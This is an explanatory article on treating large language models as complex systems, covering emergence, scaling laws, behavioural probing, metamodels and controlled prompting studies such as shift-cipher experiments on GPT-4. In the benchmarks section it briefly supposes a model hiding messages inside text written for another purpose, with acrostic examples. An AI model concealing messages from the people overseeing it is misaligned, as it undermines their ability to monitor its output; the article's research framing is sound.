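# Large language models as complex systems: emergence, behavioural probing and the limits of explanation from parts

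## What are a complex system and a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts well which word comes next in a huge collection of writing. The trained program can also answer questions, translate, write software and do some arithmetic. A complex system has many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is hard to predict from the parts; ant colonies, markets and road traffic are common examples. Some researchers study language models as complex systems. Engineers know the rule for every computation in a model, but nobody can predict from those rules what the model will do, so people have to run experiments to find out. Researchers disagree about how much the comparison explains, and especially about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

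### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, often tens of thousands or more. The model takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token on its list, the probability of that token coming next. After "apples grow on", a good model gives "trees" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one.

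A language model turns input into output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters. According to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the parameters start out random. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts them step by step so that the network becomes more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. In next-token training, the desired output is the token that comes next in a real text. Programmers choose the network's structure and the training procedure, but they don't enter facts, such as that apples grow on trees, or grammar rules, such as that "bring" needs an object. Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining because further training usually follows to make the model useful as an assistant.

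Pretraining loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions over many tokens, so lower is better. The error for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6.

The scale of a training run is its size, in parameters, in data or in computation. As scale goes up, loss goes down, and it does so with a regularity that surprised many people in the field. A common way to write this scaling law is

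L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that no model gets below (text is never perfectly predictable), and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the next factor of ten does the same again. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and removes a slightly smaller amount of error. The curve has no jumps in it.

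The law describes an average over all kinds of text, though, and doesn't give a score for any particular task. CSET notes that performance on individual tasks changes much less evenly than the average. Some researchers report abilities found in large models but not in small ones.

To use a trained model, a person supplies a prompt, which is the text for the model to continue. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can always pick the most likely token, but more often it uses sampling, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, so a single answer is poor evidence about a model. Chance also affects training, through the starting values of the parameters and the order of the texts. A number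 called the random seed fixes these choices, so a researcher can repeat a training run with a different seed and keep everything else the same.

Most claims about what a model can do are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a benchmark might ask a model to add three-digit numbers a few hundred times and score it by the share of answers it gets right.

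### Complex systems

Anderson (1972) set out the idea behind complex systems in *More Is Different*. A physicist, he fully accepted reductionism, the view that all ordinary matter, living or not, obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he rejected the inference, which many of his colleagues drew, that anyone who knows these laws can start from them and rebuild everything else. His favourite example was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did.

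Anderson's simplest example is a molecule. Ammonia has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms arranged in a pyramid, and the nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and back some 30 billion times a second. Over any ordinary stretch of time, the nitrogen spends as long on one side as on the other, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate, although theory still predicted that it would. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, made by a living thing, keeps its handedness. The same laws govern all four molecules, but the sensible description changes somewhere along the series, and a chemist would learn nothing useful about sugar by treating it like ammonia.

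Anderson allowed that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biological or cultural ones. Applying the vocabulary of complexity to neural networks calls for the same caution.

That vocabulary now belongs to its own loosely defined field. Newman (2011), in *Complex Systems*, says the field has no precise technical definition of its subject. His working definition is a system of many interacting parts whose behaviour together is more than the sum of their individual behaviours. Having many parts does not by itself make a system complex. A car has thousands, but as CSET points out, an engineer can explain the car by going through them and can swap a broken one for an identical one with a predictable result, whereas nobody can explain or repair a bureaucracy this way.

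Talk of parts and wholes assumes a micro level of description, which lists the state of every part, and a macro level, which describes the whole. What counts as a part or a whole depends on the question. Bedau remarks in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that a cell is the whole for someone who studies its molecules and a part for someone who studies the organism. In a language model, the parts might be single parameters, artificial neurons or larger groups of neurons, and the macro level is usually the text it produces.

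The step from micro to macro is coarse-graining: replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones, as temperature replaces the motions of molecules. Many different micro states end up as the same macro state. Anyone can do this badly. The average darkness of a printed page is a summary of its ink, and it is useless for guessing what the next page is about. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a test for doing it well. Let *f* be the rule that carries the micro state *x* one step forward in time, *G* the coarse-graining, and *F* a rule that works on the summary alone. The summary is a theory in its own right if

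G(f(x)) = F(G(x))

at least approximately. In words: let the system run and then summarise, or summarise first and run the summary forward, and the answer should be the same. Weather forecasters rely on this when they work with pressure and wind and ignore individual air molecules. Carroll and Parola stress how unusual it is, because throwing away information normally ruins prediction.

Some systems also undergo phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in a system's organisation when a control quantity crosses a critical value. A control quantity is something an experimenter can turn up or down, such as temperature. Water, for example, freezes at zero degrees. Newman describes a jamming transition in motorway traffic, where the control quantity is the density of cars and speeds drop suddenly once the density passes a critical point. Anderson notes that a phase transition is perfectly sharp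 only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many parts. Finite systems only approximate this sharpness, which matters when the system is small.

In *Emergence*, a long review that covers fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty, rather than abruptness, as the mark of emergence. An emergent property is one that the whole has but its parts lack, as a piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany such properties, but in McKenzie's judgement nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for them.

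### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls a macro state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by working through every step. This definition suits computer models particularly well. The position of a pendulum is not weakly emergent, because a formula can give its position an hour from now without computing the steps in between.

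The Game of Life passes this test. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, with one rule. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on at the previous step; a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them were, and otherwise turns off. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly across the grid and throws off small patterns that glide away. The rule and the starting pattern completely determine whether it will grow for ever, but Bedau knew of no way to find out except to let it run. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. In his view, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

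Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks this account is too broad. She also requires the macro states to be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them. This requirement seems right for science, because scientists want to find a pattern at the higher level, not just a long computation.

Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the lower-level rules, which is a looser definition than Bedau's and depends more on the observer. Carroll and Parola object that a strongly emergent mind would require the equations of physics to give wrong predictions for the electrons in a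 brain. This objection works against emergent powers that change how particles move, but it has less force against Chalmers's claim about consciousness, which does not by itself require particles to behave differently.

The dispute about language models concerns weak emergence. CSET sets strong emergence aside as plainly inapplicable to deep learning. Anyone with enough hardware can compute a model's output token by token from the parameters, the prompt and the random draws, and that computation fully accounts for the output. But people have no short cut for knowing what a model will write without running it, or what a larger model will be able to do without training it. Nobody has proved that such a short cut is impossible, so the evidence does not establish that language models strictly meet Bedau's definition, and it is safer to call their behaviour "hard to predict from the parts".

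### A transition in a random network

A network of a million nodes, with pairs joined at random, illustrates most of these ideas. The control quantity is *c*, the average number of links per node. The outcome of interest is the size of the largest cluster, where a cluster is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another along links.

At c = 0.5, the largest cluster contains only dozens of the network's million nodes. Above c = 1, a single giant cluster forms, and at c = 1.5 it holds about 58% of the nodes. The cluster forms without a plan, from links that are all of the same kind.

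The share S of nodes in the giant cluster comes from a short argument. A node lies outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average c·S of its links do lead in, and because the links fall independently at random, the chance that none does is e^(−cS). So 1 − S = e^(−cS), or

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. When c is 1 or less, it is the only solution, because the right-hand side stays below S for every positive S. When c is greater than 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the giant cluster. For c = 1.5, this solution is S ≈ 0.583.

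At c = 1, the giant cluster's share of the nodes abruptly starts to rise, but it does so without a jump. The share is very small just above 1 and reaches about 18% at c = 1.1. Someone who measured only the largest cluster's share, and only below 1, would see values near zero and no warning of the change. The average size of the cluster a node belongs to does give a warning. A node has c neighbours on average, each of those leads to about c more, and so on, so below c = 1 this average is 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) nodes. It is 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1.

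The giant cluster's size is also not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because we can predict it with a one-line equation, without building the network. A system can change abruptly and still be predictable if we have the right theory or look at the right quantity.

CSET finds that confusion over the word "emergence" has hampered discussion of language models, so three senses of it need separate names. Emergent behaviour is a regularity of the whole system that is hard to predict from the dynamics of its components. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict. Strict emergence is a reorganisation that lets us predict a system from a few higher-level variables without tracking its components.

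## What does it mean to study a language model as a complex system?

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) that researchers should find out what language models do before trying to explain how the parts do it. They class language models as complex systems because the models show emergent behaviour. Their definition of emergence doesn't involve scale, so a behaviour can be emergent even if the smallest models have it too. The *Journal of Social Computing* published a nearly identical version of the paper in June 2025.

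### The Newformer

Most large language models are Transformers. A Transformer is a neural network built around attention, a mechanism that lets the computation at one position in a text use information from any earlier position. Older language models were mostly recurrent networks, which processed a text one step at a time and kept a running summary of what came before.

Holtzman and colleagues imagine that a company tomorrow releases the Newformer, a successor to the Transformer. It has no attention and includes components that ordinary backpropagation can't handle. It beats every Transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks, and independent laboratories confirm this, even on brand-new benchmarks. The training data are public, but training costs so much that nobody, including the company, can afford to repeat it. Smaller versions show neither the performance nor the interesting behaviour.

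These conditions rule out the usual ways of studying a network. Tools for visualising attention have nothing to show, and nobody can change one ingredient and retrain the model to measure the effect, or experiment on a smaller version. But anyone can still give the Newformer prompts and study its output. They can test whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, as Transformers tend to, and whether it copies stretches of a passage word for word when paraphrasing it. They can also measure how many worked examples it needs in a prompt before its performance on a task stops improving. The answers would give researchers who later examine the network's internals something specific to look for. The tests could also be reused on other models. For example, researchers found years ago that spelling mistakes in the input badly disrupt translation systems, and they could run the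 same test on any system that takes text, however it works inside.

A milder version of this has already happened. Researchers had built tools for looking inside LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network, and many of these displayed the "gates" that control what an LSTM keeps in its running summary. The field then moved on to Transformers, which have no such gates, before anyone had a theory of what LSTM language models could and couldn't do. In 2023 Holtzman and colleagues also thought that the cost of training was pushing the field towards the Newformer's situation. They estimated that the computation for a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, would cost about half a million dollars, more than most laboratories could spend.

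### A behaviour as a rule that predicts

Holtzman and colleagues give "behaviour" a formal meaning. They treat a model as a function

M : X × R → Y

where X is the set of possible inputs, R is the source of randomness (for a language model, the draws that pick each token) and Y is the set of possible outputs. A behaviour is a second function,

B : X → F

which takes an input and returns a prediction about some feature of the output. For example, B might take a prompt and predict whether the output will get stuck in a repetition loop, with the same phrase coming round again and again. For a program that makes pictures, B might give the probability that the picture contains a dog. B depends only on the input and not on the random draws, so it can capture a tendency but can't foresee the luck of a particular run.

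A good rule reduces uncertainty about the output. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is the average of −log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome, and for a fair coin it is exactly 1 bit. The explanatory power of B is the mutual information between the rule's predictions and the model's outputs:

I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

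The first term on the right is our uncertainty about the output before we know what B predicts, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know it.

Here is a simplified example, which looks only at whether a loop occurs. Suppose that outputs fall into loops for 80% of prompts that ask for a long story and for 10% of prompts that ask a factual question, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Loops then occur 45% of the time overall, and the uncertainty about whether one will occur is

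−0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55 ≈ 0.993 bits

Someone who knows that the prompt asks for a story has 0.722 bits of uncertainty, and someone who knows that it is a question has 0.469 bits. The average is 0.595 bits. Knowing the kind of prompt therefore removes 0.993 − 0.595, or about 0.40 of the 0.99 bits of uncertainty.

The full definition is much more demanding because it compares B with the whole output. A page of text can carry hundreds of bits, while a rule with two possible answers can supply at most one. Almost any single behaviour will seem weak by that standard, so Holtzman and colleagues want researchers to specify which aspect of the output a rule predicts, as well as how much information it gives.

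The result also depends on which prompts people use. If 95% of the prompts ask for stories, the same rule for the same model gives only about 0.08 bits out of 0.79, because there is less to learn from the kind of prompt. At the extreme, a researcher could treat every possible string of characters as equally likely, which Holtzman and colleagues call the mechanistic distribution. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a rule about stories would be useless, and a rule that did well would be closer to a complete reverse-engineering of the network.

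### Metamodels and the useless perfect explanation

Maximising information has an awkward consequence. If a model always picks the most likely token, its output doesn't depend on chance, and the rule that predicts it best is the model itself. A researcher who "explains" M by running a copy of M predicts everything and understands nothing. Holtzman and colleagues call this a degenerate behaviour. To discourage it they bring in the length of the rule, and look for the B that minimises

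|C(B)| + α·H(M(X,R) | B(X))

Here |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write B in some code C, the second part is the uncertainty that B leaves, and α sets the weight of that uncertainty. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor that favours short hypotheses that explain a lot.

Suppose the rule about stories and questions takes 200 bits to write down. The total is 0.993α without the rule and 200 + 0.595α with it, so the rule lowers the total once α exceeds about 500. A copy of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits. If the model's output doesn't depend on chance, the copy leaves no uncertainty, so its total is 112 billion. The short rule has a lower total than the copy unless α is above roughly 190 billion.

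So the formula excludes the useless explanation only if the researcher chooses a sensible α, and the formula provides no way to choose one. The result also depends on the code used to write the explanation. "Prompts that ask for a story" is short because English speakers already know what a story is. A code that had to define stories in terms of strings of letters would need far more than 200 bits.

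A set of rules chosen in this way is a metamodel, a simpler model that predicts what another model will do. Researchers can check whether a rule they found with one set of prompts also predicts the model's outputs for other prompts, without retraining anything. This differs from the usual question of whether a model trained on one body of text will do well on new text. Carroll and Parola's test for coarse-graining is stricter because their summary has to run forward in time by its own rule, whereas a metamodel only has to relate an input to some feature of the output and can ignore what happens in between.

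### Why benchmarks rarely find behaviours

In 2019, people found that they could get GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to summarise an article by putting "TL;DR" after it. On the internet, "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") often comes just before a summary. Holtzman and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a benchmark could have led to this discovery. Someone had to look at what GPT-2 wrote, suspect a pattern and try it out before there was anything to score.

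Benchmarks can suggest what to investigate. If a model does well on one task and badly on another that seems very similar, its outputs are worth reading to find out why. The scores alone won't explain the difference, because people often don't know what a benchmark tests. Holtzman and colleagues mention image-captioning systems that got higher marks for describing objects missing from the picture, because this brought their wording closer to that of the reference captions. On SNLI, a benchmark for judging how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it, systems given only one of the two sentences could still do well, so a good score didn't prove that a system had reasoned about the pair.

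Once a behaviour is known, researchers can use it to design new tests. Suppose someone notices that a model can hide messages in text it writes for another purpose. A single benchmark for hidden messages would show little about how this behaviour combines with the model's other abilities, which matters more. Holtzman and colleagues suggest combining the behaviour with existing tasks, and they illustrate this with a limerick about generative models and a function for Fibonacci numbers, both written by GPT-4. Each spells out "pooch" in the first letters of its lines or comments. They admit that getting these examples took a lot of human selection, so GPT-4 couldn't do this reliably.

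Holtzman and colleagues still consider benchmarks the best way for different laboratories to compare models, but they object to using them to discover or describe behaviour. The distinction isn't sharp, since a careful test of one behaviour, run on many models with a fixed scoring rule, is also a benchmark.

### Copying

The main example is copying. A summary of a news article usually has to repeat names that were not in the model's training data, so a model that can't copy will summarise badly. In 2017, researchers added a special copying component to a recurrent network for this reason, but transformers can copy without one.

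Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, tested whether a language model can copy a name from much earlier in its context. They trained a 64-layer Transformer to predict text one character at a time and gave it a 512-character passage about Mary, Queen of Scots. They replaced the first "elizabeth" in the passage with an invented name, "zjakdmu bmijwxn", and changed the second to "she". They also put the invented name into the continuation, 434 characters after its first appearance, and recorded how highly the model ranked each correct character. The model did not predict the opening "z", but it predicted the rest of "zjakdmu" correctly. It ranked the "b" of the surname second and predicted the remaining letters correctly. As a control, they ran the same continuation after the original passage, which doesn't contain the invented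 name. The model could not predict the name there, so it must have been copying from the context in the first test.

Holtzman and colleagues present what followed as a success for starting with behaviour. Researchers first saw copying in the output, then looked for its cause and found it in the attention heads. A Transformer has many attention heads working in parallel. One part of a head determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines how those tokens change the prediction. When a copying head draws on a token, that token becomes more likely to come next.

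Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such heads in very small attention-only Transformers. They multiplied out the weight matrices so that each head became a pair of tables with a row and a column for every token. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. They looked at the largest entries and saw copying nearly everywhere. By their summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. In two-layer models they found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Induction heads, which form abruptly during training, explained how these small models picked up patterns from their context.

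The history of copying supports Holtzman and colleagues' argument less well than they suggest. They describe copying as a side effect of the Transformer's design, which was meant for efficient computation. But it was expected by Al-Rfou and colleagues, who reasoned that attention should make it easy to copy over long distances and ran an experiment to check. This was a rough prediction of the whole's behaviour from a fact about its parts. Elhage and colleagues noticed how much copying there was by reading weights.

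Reading weights also revealed behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. An attention head in a one-layer model stores which earlier word it attends to separately from how that word affects the next one. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Someone who saw only the model's outputs would take a preference for "keep … in bay" to be a meaningless slip.

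In the thought experiment, the Newformer is so hard to study partly because its small versions lack its interesting behaviour. But Elhage and colleagues made progress on copying because models with one or two layers do it. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to study behaviour first only when small models are uninformative, and they were very informative about copying, the example that Holtzman and colleagues use most.

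### Easier to study than a brain

Complex systems are notoriously difficult to study, but Holtzman and colleagues argue that generative models are the easiest ones anyone has had to work with. They claim five main advantages and explain why researchers lose most of the benefit when they can access a model only through a company's online interface.

| Advantage | With the model's weights | Through a company's interface |
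|---|---|---|
| Full recording of the state | Researchers can save every number in the network at every step | Outsiders can't check that a saved state is complete or unaltered |
| Known low-level rules | Researchers can compute each state exactly from the one before | Outsiders have to guess at parts of the design |
| Exact repetition | Researchers can rerun an experiment and get the same probabilities | The company may change the model without notice |
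| Free perturbation | Researchers can alter any weight and still keep the original | Some companies allow extra training, but outsiders can't verify what it changed |
| No observer effects | The same input gives the same probabilities, whoever sends it and why | The company may correct a behaviour after a test, which affects later tests |

Psychologists have nothing like this. A brain scanner can't record every neuron, an experiment can never be repeated on exactly the same subject, and nobody can damage part of a person's brain to see what happens and then undo the damage. Open weights restore nearly everything in the table. A few fast methods of computation give slightly different results from run to run, but researchers can avoid them if they accept a slower program. To trace a behaviour back to the text that produced it, though, a researcher also needs the training data.

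Holtzman and colleagues add a sixth advantage, which is that some models' output is always in a form people understand. Readers are good at noticing when writing is slightly wrong, and most named behaviours, such as repetition loops, are failures that somebody noticed this way.

The last of the five advantages in the table, that language models have no observer effects, needs the most care. The horse Clever Hans seemed clever because he read the reactions of people around him, and a model can't see the experimenter's face. Holtzman and Tan (2025) repeat the claim in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. But the experimenter writes the prompt, and Holtzman and colleagues accept that its wording can reveal what the experimenter expects. The wording can also reveal that there is an experiment, and later researchers have challenged the claim for this reason.

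Holtzman and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that full recording and known rules "completely remove any worry about hidden variables". Researchers can inspect every variable, but they still don't know which of the billions of recorded numbers matter, and this difficulty led people to call the models complex.

### Predictions or an agenda

The random network has a control quantity, a critical value and an equation for the size of the giant cluster. Holtzman and colleagues offer nothing comparable for language models. They borrow the definition of a complex system and the advice to study each level in its own terms, but not the mathematics of phase transitions. So far, their framing is a research agenda. It gives reason to expect surprises from a language model, but no way to predict what they will be.

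Holtzman and colleagues think names for behaviours are very unlikely to go out of date as fast as tools for looking at attention, because any model trained to imitate human writing should show patterns that people can recognise. Copying offers some support for this forecast, since researchers have observed it in both LSTMs and Transformers, despite their different designs. But the forecast doesn't specify which behaviours will survive a change of architecture, so hardly any result could count against it.

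Holtzman and Tan require each claim about an individual behaviour to be one that an experiment could refute. For example, they claim that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves a model's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. They aim to find behaviour that was "*a priori* unlikely" because earlier models couldn't do it, but "*a posteriori* predictable" because people can now rely on it. Experiments can also show that a claim is too broad. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but it had trouble encoding one, so it didn't have a general grasp of ciphers. Such claims are predictions about an existing model and don't necessarily hold for the next one. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being prompted to think step by step.

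Holtzman and Tan go further, arguing that prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for, while studying models' internals has mostly confirmed what people already suspected. They support this with case histories they picked themselves, and the "keep in bay" error is evidence against it. They also regard the two approaches as complementary, which is easier to defend.

### Sorting behaviours

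The agenda also needs a sensible way to divide behaviour into kinds. Holtzman and colleagues sketch one that compares a model's output with its training text:

- Shared behaviour appears in both. GPT-2 summarised after "TL;DR" because people do.
- Idiosyncratic behaviour appears in the output without any obvious source in the training text, as when a translation system returns an empty translation.
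- Contingent behaviour is a pattern in the output that comes from a different pattern in the training text. Their example is a set of nonsense words that seemed to have fixed meanings for DALL·E 2, an image generator.
- Unexpressed behaviour appears only in the training text. In 2023 their example was the consistency of a very long story.

This is a clear scheme for tracing where behaviours come from, but it doesn't settle where one behaviour ends and another begins. In one of their diagrams, in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) is a behaviour, and in another it is a skill that a behaviour supports. Copying is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tried several mathematical definitions of a copying head and weren't fully satisfied with any of them. In slightly larger models they often saw heads that carry over the gender, number or tense of nearby words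 without repeating the words, and they thought this was also copying in some meaningful sense. With the nonsense words, an experiment can show that a particular word doesn't have the meaning someone proposed, but it is hard to think of one that would show there is no hidden vocabulary at all.

Under the formal definition, once a researcher has fixed the prompts, the feature of interest, the code and the value of α, one way of dividing up behaviour can be better than another because it predicts more with shorter rules. Other choices may favour a different division. For example, someone who wants to prevent repetition loops in stories may rightly use quite different categories from someone who wants to stop a model from copying out private letters.

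Holtzman and colleagues don't calculate this score for any real model, so it remains unknown whether a short list of behaviours would account for much of what a language model writes. They expected the full list to be long. They believed that cataloguing the general behavioural principles of the models already released would have taken decades, even if all progress had stopped in 2023.

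## How does a controlled prompting study show what a model does?

Each entry in a catalogue of behaviours needs more evidence than a few striking outputs. Holtzman and Tan separate three activities that people tend to group together as "prompting". Prompt engineering means searching for the wording that gets the best results from one model on one task, often by trial and error and without trying to learn why it works. Exploratory prompting means trying new prompts to see whether the model does something unexpected. A prompting study varies the prompt in a planned way to test a hypothesis about the output.

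The same sentence can be used in prompt engineering, exploration and a controlled study. An engineer adds "let's think step by step" because it raised the score. An explorer tries it and notices that the model now writes out its working. Someone running a controlled study has to say beforehand what the sentence should change, then run a test that could realistically show the prediction is wrong.

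### The steps of a study

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether "let's think step by step" makes a particular model more accurate on arithmetic problems. She writes two prompts that differ only in whether they include that sentence, and keeps the questions, model version and sampling settings the same. She then collects many answers under each prompt and compares their accuracy.

It is hard to change only one thing in a prompt. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both models did much better when the prompt began by describing the task as temperature conversion. They also improved, though less, when it began "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information about the task. Without this third prompt, the researchers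 would have attributed the whole improvement to the mention of temperature.

Next comes the question of how many answers to collect. If accuracy is p₁ under one prompt and p₂ under the other, with n independent runs of each, chance alone typically moves the difference between them by about one standard error:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% with 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the rise is about 1.4 standard errors. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 15% of such experiments. With 1,000 runs per prompt, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the same rise is about 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments.

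Independence matters because a researcher who collects a thousand answers to one question learns a lot about that question but very little about arithmetic. Ten answers to each of 100 questions also fall well short of 1,000 independent runs, because some questions are hard however often the model tries them. If the model always picks the most likely token, repeating a question adds almost nothing, so the researcher needs more questions.

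Using the same questions under both prompts makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the model answers each of 100 questions once under each prompt, and the extra sentence turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 2 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy again rises by 10 points, but the 86 questions whose results don't change add no noise, so the rise is now about 2.8 standard errors.

Besides accuracy, the researcher can compare how far off the wrong answers are, or what probability the model gave to the right answer. Finally, she repeats the experiment with other wordings and models. Holtzman and Tan see this last step as a way to separate general behaviours from the quirks of one model. They point out that step-by-step prompting has worked across several model families, at least for large models.

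### The cipher experiments

In a shift cipher with a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and z wraps round to a. To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back. Anyone who can do this for one shift can do it for all of them.

McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect a language model to behave differently. Developers train these models to predict internet text, so the models should do better on tasks that are common there, even when a rarer task is no harder. Shift ciphers are a good test because how often a shift is used has little to do with its difficulty. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in tutorials (Julius Caesar is supposed to have used 3), but hardly anyone uses a shift of 2.

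McCoy and colleagues first counted how often each shift occurs in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. They then took 100 sentences from a news site, encoded them with each of the 25 possible shifts, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt always named the shift and included a worked example. For shifts of 2 and 13, they also gave the models plain English to encode.

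| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, shift of 1 | 0% | 82% |
| Decode, shift of 2 | 0% | 2% |
| Decode, shift of 3 | 0% | 76% |
| Decode, shift of 13 | 21% | 51% |
| Encode, shift of 13 | 2% | 21% |

GPT-4 scored below 3% on all 22 of the less common shifts. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 sits between two shifts that GPT-4 usually got right. With 100 sentences, the gap between 82% and 2% is about 20 times its standard error of roughly 4 points. The gap between 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3 is only about one standard error, so it isn't evidence that 1 is easier. The result for a shift of 13 doesn't fit the link between frequency and accuracy well, because 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from C4,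 which is plausible but untested.

The difference between encoding and decoding is stranger, because with a shift of 13 they are the same operation. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back. A program written to do one would therefore also do the other. But decoding produces English, while encoding produces gibberish.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text. They tested this by replacing words in their sentences with unlikely ones of the same length and then shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding messages with each letter shifted 13 places fell from 51% to 13%. In another experiment, they changed one word per sentence. In one coded message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded this as "were changed".

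Bayes' rule shows why a system that predicts text might do this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second makes no difference. For a model that hasn't fully learned the cipher, several candidates remain possible. Suppose the code fits "chanted" ten times better than "changed", but "changed" is a hundred times more likely in that sentence. "Changed" is then ten times more likely overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's errors look like those of a system that calculates these two factors separately, not that GPT-4 does so. On a shift of 10, where GPT-4 extracted almost no information from the input, it sometimes produced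 famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

A researcher could also measure such a leaning with a task that has no right answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models from Google and Meta receive random strings of letters and must name the shift. A random string fits all 26 possible shifts (counting no shift) equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

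McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks, which makes the cipher results more convincing. Their sorting experiment is especially well controlled because it tests numbers as well as words. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and in reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time, but it scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order. The C4 corpus contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of its reverse, but slightly more mentions of descending order than of ascending order. Frequency therefore fits both results, whereas a general difficulty with sorting backwards would fit only the result for words.

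### Sparks and embers

Holtzman and Tan pair this work with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues explored an early version of GPT-4 in 2023. Holtzman and Tan describe it as exploratory prompting that suggested many new abilities, such as writing stories with hidden messages and programming a small 3D game from scratch.

One working game shows that a model can sometimes write one, but not how often it succeeds or which small change to the request would have ruined the result. McCoy and colleagues tested for both, but on much simpler tasks. Their claims are also narrower than people sometimes assume. They concluded that some tasks are harder than others for the model, not that it can't do them, so they could use plain prompts even though more elaborate ones would have raised the scores. Because they tested a later version of GPT-4 than Bubeck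 and colleagues did, their results don't refute anything in *Sparks*, but they do weaken the inference from one impressive output to a general skill.

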